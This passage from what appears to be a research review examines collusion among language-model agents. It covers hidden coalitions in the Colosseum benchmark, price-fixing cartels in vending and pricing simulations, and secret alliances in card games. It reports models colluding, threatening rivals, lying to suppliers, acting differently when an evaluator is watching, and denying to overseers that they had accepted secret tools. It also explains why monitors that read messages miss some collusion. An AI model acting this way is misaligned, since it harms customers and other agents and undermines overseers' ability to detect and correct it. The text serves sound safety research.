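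Scarcity didn't make these agents more hostile to outsiders either. When Lee limited how often they could cooperate or offer alliances, the difference in trust fell in every model. This may be because the limit restricted the friendly actions through which agents favoured their own group. Such a limit also differs from a threat to resources or physical security, which Abdurahman (2025) found directly increased hostility between simulated groups of agents. Peaceful contact limited escalation in the same study.

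In one of Chen's scripts, two members of an agent's own group persecuted it and the rest went along. On most models, the agent then kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points instead of giving them to the other group. It had no way to attack anyone, so this doesn't show that it would have refused to. In another script, a member of the group cheated in a tournament. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96 per cent of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. Each agent decided alone to sanction the cheater, whereas agents 4 and 5 in the hunter-gatherer simulation followed a common plan and shared the burden of the attack.

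Outsiders can still lose a lot even when no agent plans against them. Suppose two groups play the one-for-one version of the task that Wang and colleagues used, and every agent divides 24 points once between one member of each group. If the groups are equally large and everyone gives 14.8 points to their own side and 9.2 to the other, the favouritism cancels out and each agent still receives 24 points on average. If one group has three agents and the other has nine, the same splits give each member of the minority about 42 points instead of the 48 it would get from even splits, and each member of the majority about 18 instead of 16. The minority loses because most of the agents dividing points belong to the other group.

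## Coalitions inside a team that has one shared objective

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum, a framework for testing whether some members of a team still work against the rest when every agent is told to maximise the same total. When two members of an ordinary team had a side channel, their messages looked more collusive. But on average across 19 models, their choices did not reliably favour the pair.

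### The task and the joint score

Colosseum's tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems. Each choice belongs to exactly one agent, and the joint score is a sum of parts that each depend on some of the choices:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_k)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the full list of choices and $\mathbf{x}_k$ contains those that affect part *k*. In a scheduling task, for example, each agent picks a time slot, and one part of the score is high if two particular agents pick the same slot. The agents exchange messages and then commit to their choices.

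There are three environments:

- In Jira, named after a program for tracking software work, each agent claims one task or none. The team gains points for each claimed task, and more for urgent ones. It loses points when a task goes to an unskilled or overbooked agent, or when two agents claim the same one.
- In Hospital, agents run departments that schedule patients, and one more agent, the provisioner, moves supplies. A patient whose whole treatment is scheduled earns the team 1,000 points minus the hours it takes, and each shortage costs 300.
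- In Meeting, agents try to schedule meetings that as many of them as possible can attend.

All agents receive a cooperative prompt and the joint score. Even this score can be a poor measure of what a designer wants. In Hospital, for example, the team also earns 15 points for each unit of supplies one hospital sends to another, whether or not the recipient needs it.

### Regret in a team of three

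Suppose agents A, B and C each choose one of four tasks. The table shows how many points each agent would earn for the team. If two agents choose the same task, both earn nothing.

| Agent | Task W | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The best plan gives Z to A, Y to B and X to C, for a joint score of 5 + 7 + 9 = 21. A and B earn 12 of those points. If they cared only about their combined score, A would take X and B would take Y, for 15 points. C's best remaining task would be W, worth 3, so the joint score would fall to 18.

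Regret is the difference between the best possible joint score and the actual one:

$$\Delta = F(\mathbf{x}^*) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

Regret here is 21 − 18 = 3, because the pair gains 3 points and C loses 6. Nakamura and colleagues rescale regret so that 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. The worst score in this example is 0, when all three choose the same task, so the rescaled regret is 3/21, or about 0.14.

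They also measure whether the coalition does better than its teammates. For each agent, they calculate how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average of these missed points among the outsiders minus the average among the members.

This measure can overlook a successful coalition. Once A has X and B has Y, C can't do better than W, and neither A nor B can gain by switching. Nobody has missed any points, so the advantage is zero even though the coalition left C 6 points worse off. But if the pair falsely tells C that W is taken and C settles for Z, C misses 2 points and the advantage is 2. Coalition advantage is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so it detects when outsiders choose badly from the tasks open to them, but may miss cases where members reach the best tasks first.

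### The weight agents are told and the weight they reveal

A coalition may care partly about the team and partly about itself. Nakamura and colleagues write its objective as

$$F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)F + \lambda F_c$$

where $F_c$ is the coalition's own objective and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. If $F_c$ is the total for A and B, then $F_\lambda$ is that total plus $(1-\lambda)$ times C's points. The best plan for the team is then worth $12 + 9(1-\lambda)$ to the pair, and the plan that favours A and B is worth $15 + 3(1-\lambda)$. The pair prefers the second plan when $\lambda$ is above one half.

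Agents may behave as if they had a different weight from the one their prompts specify. If their prompts tell A and B to maximise the total for all three, their instructed weight is 0. If they deliberately take X and Y anyway, they act like agents with a weight of at least one half. Nakamura and colleagues call collusion unprompted when it emerges under ordinary prompts like these, which don't tell agents to favour a coalition.

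We can infer a weight from behaviour only if the agents are good at maximising their objective. Suppose A speaks first and claims its best task, X. B then claims Y, and C takes W. The result is the same 18 points without any coalition. One of the published Jira conversations went much like this. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash took turns proposing the quickest task that suited them, and the sixth was left with a task that needed more hours than it had.

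### Two teammates get a side channel

Nakamura and colleagues allowed for ordinary mistakes by comparing each team with a control version of itself, in which all agents used one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a side channel. The prompts didn't mention collusion and presented this channel in the same way as the public one. In the prompted condition, the pair was also told to maximise its combined reward. The agents in the unprompted condition had no rivals to beat, unlike the card players to whom Zeng and Rudzicz offered a private channel.

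Each of the 19 models played the control and unprompted conditions from the same ten starting set-ups. GPT-5.4 rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, using three sets of questions, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Change from control | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

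The rise in 11 models in the first row is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the side channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about one time in three. At least 15 would rise only about one time in a hundred, so the instruction to favour the pair probably changed the agents' choices.

The averages also show an effect on messages but not on choices. In the unprompted condition, the message rating rose by 0.51 points (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The abstract describes most of the models as prone to collude once they had a secret channel, which fits the messages better than the choices.

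Individual models may still behave differently from the average. Nakamura and colleagues picked GPT-4.1 mini because its coalition advantage had risen a lot in the first test, and extended its evaluation from 10 to 50 set-ups. The side channel raised the advantage by 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30), an interval that only just excludes zero. If the 50 set-ups include the first 10, picking the model for its high result also tends to exaggerate the effect. Nakamura and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

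Larger models tended to show less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones. Cost limited the comparison across all three environments to six models. Of these, Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage, even when it was prompted to favour the pair.

### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues sort collusion into three types by comparing messages with choices. Direct collusion appears in both the messages and the choices. In attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude but often don't carry out the plan. Hidden collusion appears in the choices without clear signs in the messages.

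Kimi-K2 agents often planned to collude but didn't follow through. One possible explanation was that other agents had claimed the good tasks before the colluders could act. To test this, the researchers let the colluders choose first. The colluders still didn't take the better tasks open to them, and their regret and advantage did not change significantly.

GPT-4.1 mini is the main candidate for hidden collusion. In its test on 50 set-ups, the message rating rose by only 0.13 points while coalition advantage rose by 2.18. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in rating and the change in advantage was −0.24 in the unprompted condition and −0.14 in the prompted one. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so how collusive a model's messages sound is a poor predictor of how much its coalition gains.

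A monitor that reads only messages would flag plans that come to nothing and miss some coalitions that succeed. It can miss many of them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports an environment in which only 2 of 229 collusive episodes contained an explicit statement of the coordination. Checking only choices would miss plans that fail this time but might work with a more competent partner. It also can't distinguish coordination from choices that happened to suit both agents.

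### Ordinary coordination and honest mistakes

In one of Colosseum's private conversations, an agent suggests that it sort incoming tasks while its partner handles the documentation, so that they don't overlap. The researchers had told this pair to collude, but two agents loyal to the team would have good reason to send the same message, because duplicated work in Jira loses points for the whole team. Whether the agreement hurts anyone depends on who else was suited to those tasks, which can't be determined from the message.

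On the rating scale for the simplest set of questions, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, while the description of a 4 includes secrecy as a sign of strong collusion. If the judge can tell that messages come from a private channel, it may rate them higher for that reason alone, whatever the agents agreed. This could explain part of the average rise of half a point.

Message style may matter too. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and the side channel didn't change its rating. Models with larger increases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote longer messages and were more willing to coordinate.

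Three people also rated 36 of the conversations without knowing which condition they came from. The table shows how closely the judge's ranking matched the consensus of two of these people, and how closely the third person's ranking matched it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Question | Judge | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents collude? | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did they try to tamper with decisions in other channels? | 0.42 | 0.66 |
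| Did they plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.57 | 0.53 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though 36 conversations are too few to rule out a real gap on the second question. The people used the same questions and scales as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the scale much as a person would, but if the scale doesn't distinguish cooperation from collusion, both sets of ratings will have that flaw.

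Low joint scores are ambiguous as well. In a published conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, the first agent could review some code at a cost of 1.12 or test it at a cost of 1.57, while the second agent's costs were 1.75 and 2.45. The second agent politely suggested that the first do the review, since the first was better at reviewing, and offered to do the testing or another job itself. The suggestion was apparently well meant, but if the second agent does the testing, the pair's total cost is 3.57, compared with 3.32 if they swap the two jobs.

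Agents without a coalition also break promises to each other. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents different features to add to the same program. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both features. The agents ignored agreed plans and duplicated work even after warnings. Agents can therefore fail to do what they wrote simply because they are incompetent.

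That possibility is a particular concern with GPT-4.1 mini. In the information-sharing game of Yadav and colleagues, it completed only 6 per cent as many tasks as a perfect player, and only 14 per cent when a program answered all its requests. Refusals by its teammates can't explain the second figure. Automating one side of the exchange in this way could help here too, because it distinguishes agents that are unwilling to help from agents that are unable to.

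Colosseum's control condition deals with much of this problem. An agent that often makes mistakes should make them with or without a side channel, so mistakes alone shouldn't produce a consistent difference between the two conditions. But the side channel also gives the pair more opportunity to talk, which might improve their choices even if they discussed nothing secret. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would help separate them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) adds other useful comparisons, including agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons and agents that refuse an instruction to collude.

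### What the coalition is told to want

In further experiments, Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions in Hospital three goals. The first was to increase the members' reward while leaving the joint score about the same, which corresponds to a weight of roughly one half. The second was to increase the members' reward regardless of the effect on the team, and the third was to damage the team even at the members' own expense. The prompts contained detailed strategic advice, so the results show what coalitions can do with such advice, not what agents would do on their own.

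Some coalitions included the provisioner, which controls the supplies, and others contained only departments of the same hospital. The table shows the whole team's rescaled regret.

| Coalition's goal | With the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit members, spare the team | 0.04–0.09 | Close to a normal team |
| Benefit members at any cost | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Damage the team | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

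With the provisioner, coalitions pursuing either of the first two goals left team regret at the level of a normal team, so an overseer who watched only the joint score would have noticed nothing. These coalitions also kept their own regret low and usually had a positive coalition advantage. If they took their gains from other departments, they would count as collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, which compares members with victims, but not under one that requires the joint score to fall.

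Departments without the provisioner had fewer ways to help themselves. When they tried to benefit without harming the team, their own regret was 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for coalitions that included the provisioner. What a coalition can achieve therefore depends heavily on which choices its members control, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend watching agents like the provisioner more closely.

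For a coalition of two Kimi-K2 agents in a Jira team of six, simply asking them to favour the pair raised coalition advantage more than telling them to deceive and manipulate.

### Persuasion

Coalition members can also try to influence which tasks the others choose. Nakamura and colleagues tested three tactics in Jira: presenting poor options as helpful advice, claiming to be in charge, and offering favours in return for concessions. They ran each tactic with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and Kimi-K2 on three kinds of network. In a complete network, everyone can message everyone else. In a star, all messages pass through a central agent. In a random network, chance determines which agents are connected.

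The table gives the coalition's average regret in points across the three models, calculated from the published results for each model. Lower numbers are better for the coalition.

| Network | No persuasion | Misleading advice | Claimed authority | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 7.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Complete | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Random | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally helps the coalition, because at least one of three tactics did so in eight of the nine combinations of model and network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if persuasion had no effect, at least one tactic would beat the result without persuasion three times in four. Taken separately, the tactics reduced coalition regret in only 13 of 27 comparisons, 7 of them in the star network. Each result also comes from only five set-ups, whose outcomes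 varied widely.

When persuasion backfired, the colluders often interfered with each other. Claiming authority or trading favours raised coalition regret to as much as 2.8 times its usual level, because both colluders went for the same attractive task and incurred the penalty for duplication. Colluders who gave misleading advice avoided the worst of these failures. They were more cautious and relied on small nudges instead of bold claims.

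### False claims and the shape of the network

In Meeting, Nakamura and colleagues tested how false information spreads among GPT-4.1 mini agents. Several adversaries repeated one lie about the same victim, for example that it was travelling and unavailable all week. In most networks, belief in the lie rose roughly in line with the number of adversaries. The joint score often changed less, because a false belief about one agent doesn't necessarily disrupt the rest of the schedule.

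When each adversary lied about a different victim, fewer agents believed the lies but the joint score fell further. Belief in the lies often stayed low in complete and star networks, where any two agents are at most two steps apart and can easily check a claim with others. Restricting communication to make collusion harder may therefore also make it harder for honest agents to expose a lie. In a separate test, teams with a complete network were less susceptible to unprompted collusion through a side channel.

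Access to reliable records was even more effective. When all the agents could see a tamper-proof record of the victim's true availability, the share of false claims they accepted fell from 8 in 40 to none in 40. The adversaries sent about as many false messages as before, so the record made the agents harder to fool.

### Auditing the side channel

An auditor can also read the private messages and tell the rest of the team about any deal. Anderson describes agents coordinating through unapproved channels outside such simulations too, so this monitoring has practical uses. Nakamura and colleagues tested an auditor in Jira with pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents that they had told to collude. Another copy of the model read the side channel, looked for private agreements about who would take which task, and posted what it found on the public board. Across 40 set-ups, average coalition advantage fell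 from 3.80 points to 0.42, a drop of 3.38 (0.71 to 6.06).

This test assumes that the auditor knows about the side channel and can read it. The auditor's rule also covers any private agreement to divide up tasks, whether or not it affects anyone else, so the auditor would probably flag two loyal agents who were avoiding duplicate work. Since all the audited pairs had been told to collude, the test can't show how often the auditor raises false alarms. In Jira, though, a false alarm should do little harm, because if an innocent agreement is published, the rest of the team only learns which tasks are taken.

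## Collusion among agents told to maximise only their own score

Agents can collude without a shared score. Language-model sellers with separate profits have agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. Players told to maximise their own points have accepted secret alliances that were described to them as unfair. Collusion can be attributed to a shared score only if the same agents collude less when each has its own score.

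### Price floors between identical sellers

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

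Keeping such an agreement is harder than making it. Suppose customers buy 240 units a round at any price up to 15, choosing the cheapest seller and splitting equally between sellers who tie. If three sellers charge 15, each sells 80 units and earns 400. A seller who drops to 14.99 sells all 240 units and earns about 1,198, almost as much as in three rounds under the agreement. If the others respond by selling at cost in every later round, the seller who cheated earns nothing more. A patient agent therefore gains by cheating only if fewer than three rounds remain, counting the current one.

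With eight sellers, the agreement earns each of them only 150 a round, but a seller who cheats still earns about 1,198. Keeping the agreement therefore earns more only if at least eight rounds remain. Price floors should be harder to keep in larger groups as a result, but Anthropic doesn't report whether its larger groups colluded less, how high the floors were, or how many games it ran.

The agents kept colluding after Anthropic removed all direct communication, by watching a public board of listings and matching one another's prices to the penny. A board like this can largely replace a promise not to undercut, because it lets rivals respond to a price cut. If they can match a price of 14.99 before anyone buys, the seller who cut its price still sells only 80 units and earns 399 instead of 400.

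Identical prices don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also bring all the sellers to the same price, just above their cost of 10. Matching prices would point to collusion only if they were well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't publish the price levels. Anthropic suggests that agents fall into collusion easily because they tend to act alike, which can remove the usual competition between sellers.

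In the example, customers pay 1,200 more at a price of 15 than at cost, and the sellers gain that 1,200. The total for everyone stays the same because customers buy 240 units at either price. A measure of social welfare that adds up everyone's results would therefore not reveal this collusion. In most real markets, some customers would buy less at the higher price, so the total would fall, as it did in the three-firm example.

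### A few words in the prompt

Earlier research had found that these agents are sensitive to wording. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) used GPT-4 to set prices for competing firms. Each agent was told to put its own firm's long-run profit first, and the agents couldn't communicate. One version of the prompt included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability. Another included a statement that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but substantially higher with the first.

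Both versions gave the agents the same objective. If a remark about undercutting can change prices this much, an experiment that compares agents maximising their own score with agents maximising a shared one has to keep the rest of the prompt the same. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the objective or the accompanying advice caused the difference.

Fish and colleagues found that their results extended to auctions, where bidders who collude keep their bids low at the seller's expense. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied sellers in a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers post offers. The sellers coordinated more when they could message one another. Their willingness to coordinate varied between models and changed when an authority urged them on or an overseer watched them.

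### Cartels among vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Anderson's account of Claude forming cartels, lying and making threats came from this setting.

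Andon Labs' 2026 reports describe very different behaviour from one model to the next. The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and those for the newest models come from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Setting | Model | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Other business simulations | Claude Fable 5 | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs |
| Other business simulations | Claude Opus 4.8 | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs |
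| Five Arena games | Claude Fable 5 | The only model to propose price-fixing |
| Five Arena games | Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted proposals |
| Five Arena games | GPT-5.5 | Never accepted |
| Six Arena games | Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six |
| Four Arena games | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The difference between 9 and 4 runs is suggestive at best. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal. But email volume isn't the whole explanation, because the share of Fable 5's emails that were attempts to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

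In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing in its private reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it still considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization".

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model maintained a cartel. In one case, it considered the risk that somebody might report it, decided that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate their prices, and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also warned another agent that it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves" and would last longer in a price war. The same kind of threat supports the pact in Welfare Diplomacy, but here it protects an agreement that makes customers pay more.

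When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of being caught. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons instead. Audits and penalties might therefore restrain a model like Opus 4.8, but only while it infers that someone is checking.

Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five Arena games but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, which never joined a cartel, may have gained when the others raised their prices, since Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. But Fable 5 also did badly when it ran a business alone, so the cartels may not explain its poor result.

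### A price floor and a penny

Cartel members with separate scores also cheat one another. In a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each seller paid $1.50 per bottle. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its price to $2.14.

Suppose the three machines sell a total of 300 bottles, and every customer goes to the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If GPT-5.6 Sol alone drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Joint profit falls from $195 to $192, so an agent scored on the total for all three machines would have kept to the agreed $2.15 floor. Customers save only a cent a bottle, and will save much more only if the undercutting starts a price war.

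Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the models started coordinating prices once they knew they would compete on the same busy street. Agents with their own scores can therefore make agreements quickly and break them just as quickly. A shared score should make such agreements more stable, which is worse for customers.

The newest models formed no cartels, which is encouraging, especially because Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. This also fits Anthropic's explanation that Claude's earlier cartels came from particular parts of its training. But a cartel needs at least two willing members, and these three models played against one another in only four games. A model that refuses to collude with some rivals might accept a better offer from others.

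The three models also harmed outsiders when acting alone. All of them lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and finished with an average of $10,530, well ahead of Opus 5.5's $8,094 and Grok 4.7's $7,930. Telling an agent to maximise only its own score gives it no reason to care about suppliers or customers, except where their reactions affect its profit.

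### Fairness between sellers, at the buyers' expense

In the bidding game of Yao and colleagues, Gemini agents reached what the paper calls the social optimum by bidding less, which cost the network operator most of its income. Yao and colleagues also had the agents play an output game. Each of two agents chooses a quantity $x_i$ and earns

$$\pi_i = x_i\,(15 - x_1 - x_2)$$

In one of their games, both agents began with an output of 5, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. In round 2, agent 1 cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5. Agent 1's profit fell from 25 to 24 points, and agent 2's rose by five. Agent 2 then began to reduce its output, and by round 5 both had settled at 3.75, which maximises their joint profit.

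| | Both produce 5 | Both produce 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's profit | 25 | 28.1 |
| Agents' total | 50 | 56.3 |
| Buyers' gains | 50 | 28.1 |
| Total for everyone | 100 | 84.4 |

The last two rows use the same measure of buyers' gains as the three-firm example, half the square of total output. Yao and colleagues count only the agents, so they record an improvement of 6.3 points. Once buyers count too, the move to the "social optimum" lowers the total by 15.6. (Their formula can also describe two buyers who drive up the price when they buy more. In that case the supplier bears the loss, which is just as large if its costs rise in the same way.)

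Yao and colleagues found that ideas of fairness were central to the agents' reasoning. The agents considered what was fair to each other, but their objective did not require them to consider the buyers or the operator. Buyers pay more as the agents show more respect for each other's interests.

To describe the agents' behaviour, Yao and colleagues calculate how much weight $\theta$ an agent appears to put on the other's profit. It is the same kind of weight as $w$ in the three-firm market. For two agents, it satisfies

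$$15 - 2x_i - x_j = \theta\,x_j$$

At 5 units each, $\theta$ is 0, as expected if each agent considers only its own profit in the current round. At 3.75 each, it is 1, as if each agent's score included the other's profit in full. Someone who saw only the middle of the game couldn't tell that these agents had separate scores rather than a shared one.

Near the end of the game, colluding agents behave differently from agents that share a score. In round 9, an agent raised its output to 4.5, which implies a weight of 0.6. In the final round, it chose the quantity that was best for itself, so the implied weight fell to zero. Agents that shared a score would have stayed at 3.75, because that output maximises their joint profit in every round.

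The researchers also tested how an agent responds to cheating. In round 6, they made its opponent produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to the agent's 3.75. The agent retaliated by producing 5. In the next round, they had the opponent cut its output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. Punishing cheating and then forgiving it helps sustain a cartel as well as a peace treaty.

Yao and colleagues propose a formula for the weight that makes it proportional to the number of rounds left and cuts it sharply after a betrayal. The formula fits their example poorly, because in round 5 of a ten-round game it allows a weight of at most 0.6, while the agents' choices implied a weight of 1.

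Much of the cooperation probably came from the prompt. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds, without further advice, changed their choices slowly, and their results depended on where they started. In the bidding game, agents cooperated when the prompt also recommended low bids. All three prompts gave each agent its own score, but they differed in how far ahead they told the agent to look and whether they suggested a plan.

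The agents also stopped cooperating once the gap between their valuations of the good was large enough, and switched abruptly to whatever was best for themselves. Collusion between very unequal sellers may therefore be rarer than these games between equals suggest.

### An offer to join a secret alliance

In the pricing games, the experimenters decided whether agents had a private channel. In two four-player games, Zeng and Rudzicz instead let agents choose whether to acquire one.

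In Liar's Bar, a card game, players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming that they all match a target card. Only the next player may challenge a claim, and the loser of a challenge faces a growing risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players pick apples in an orchard beside a river. Pollution in the river eventually stops new apples from growing, so somebody has to spend time cleaning the river. A player can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

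An agent could receive one of two tools, a private channel or a stream of strategic hints. In the standard version of the offer, the agent read that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also accept or refuse. The tool worked only if both accepted, and neither lost anything by refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged in its explanations that accepting was unfair, but did so anyway because of the strategic benefit.

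An agent that wanted to collude still needed a partner that would agree. Agents most often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hints, and GPT-4.1 chose it 97 per cent of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers of hints led to a working alliance. A single honest model can therefore prevent many alliances if the other players ask it first.

### How the description changed the answer

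Qwen2.5-72B's refusal depended on how the tool was described, and so did that of at least one other model. A neutral description kept the detail that access was private and exclusive but left out any mention of unfairness. The table gives each version's acceptance rates for the two models that had refused and for four newer models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested separately in the card game.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
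|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The newer models refused tools openly described as unfair much more often than most of the original twelve did. But someone recruiting an agent into a cartel would have no reason to call the cartel unfair, so the columns for neutral descriptions are a better guide to what would happen in practice.

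Accepting a neutrally described channel wouldn't show that an agent had agreed to do anything wrong if it accepted whatever it was offered, so Zeng and Rudzicz gave harmless tools the same neutral description. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted those tools at most 37 per cent of the time. The exclusive advantage seems to be why they accepted the channel, at least when no one had pointed out what it would do to the other players.

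Mentioning an evaluator also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 68 to 36 per cent when it was told that an evaluator could inspect its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutrally described tools whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including when it was told that the evaluator couldn't see the decision.

Zeng and Rudzicz later asked the newer agents whether they had accepted a tool. Agents denied it in 72 of the 456 cases where they had accepted a secret tool, and in 65 of those 72 they also kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see only the agent's public statement, not the record. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a secret tool, but it often denied accepting fair tools too. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but not fair ones, and Claude Opus 5 never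 lied about either kind. Asking agents about their alliances is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a record.

### What the allies did to the others

Zeng and Rudzicz ran complete games only with four small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds per condition. In Liar's Bar, the private channel was available from game 20 of 50. The allies' challenge rate then averaged 31 per cent, compared with 98 per cent without the channel. They bluffed slightly more often, 51 per cent of the time instead of 44, but their points per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8.

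Their messages help to explain the gain. About 80 per cent of the 1,869 private messages shared information about the sender's cards, and 74 per cent contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Only the next player in turn may challenge, so this promise protects an ally's bluffs only when the partner sits next. The two outsiders get no such protection.

In Cleanup, once the tools were in use, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others. Their total scores barely grew after that, while the allies kept earning points.

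To measure how evenly the players' scores were distributed, Zeng and Rudzicz used

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j}|s_i - s_j|}{n\,(s_1 + \dots + s_n)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total score of player $i$, there are $n$ players, and the sum in the numerator counts each pair of players once. The measure is 1 if all scores are equal. If two allies have 30 points each and two outsiders have 10 each, it is 0.75.

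| Game | No secret tool | Private channel | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

If the two allies in Cleanup had equal scores, and the two outsiders did too, a value of 0.670 would mean each ally had almost five times as many points as each outsider. Without a tool, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.3.

The hints are weaker evidence of what agents do by themselves. In the Liar's Bar hints, the researchers supplied the collusive plan by telling allies to challenge the outsiders instead of each other. Agents with the private channel had to devise their own plan, and when they did, scores were more unequal in both games. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that these alliances fit Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion.

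The allies still had separate scores, and in a competitive card game each would eventually have done better by turning on the other. Until then, the pacts raised both allies' scores. These results come from small, weak models, and stronger ones might cheat their partners sooner, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the price floor.

### Taking out the instruction to maximise

In one test, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules, the scoring system and the openly unfair offers. The table shows how often each model accepted the offers.

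| Model | Channel, told to maximise | Channel, not told | Hints, told to maximise | Hints, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the instruction to maximise their own score, all eight open-weight models behaved exactly as before, including Qwen2.5-72B, which still refused every offer. But GPT-4.1 usually turned down the hints, and DeepSeek-R1 became less willing to accept either tool. In a separate sample of 20 offers without the instruction, GPT-4.1 refused the hints 18 times and mentioned fairness every time. When it accepted the hints under the instruction, it had often recognised that they were unfair, so the instruction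 seems to have changed how much fairness counted in its decision.

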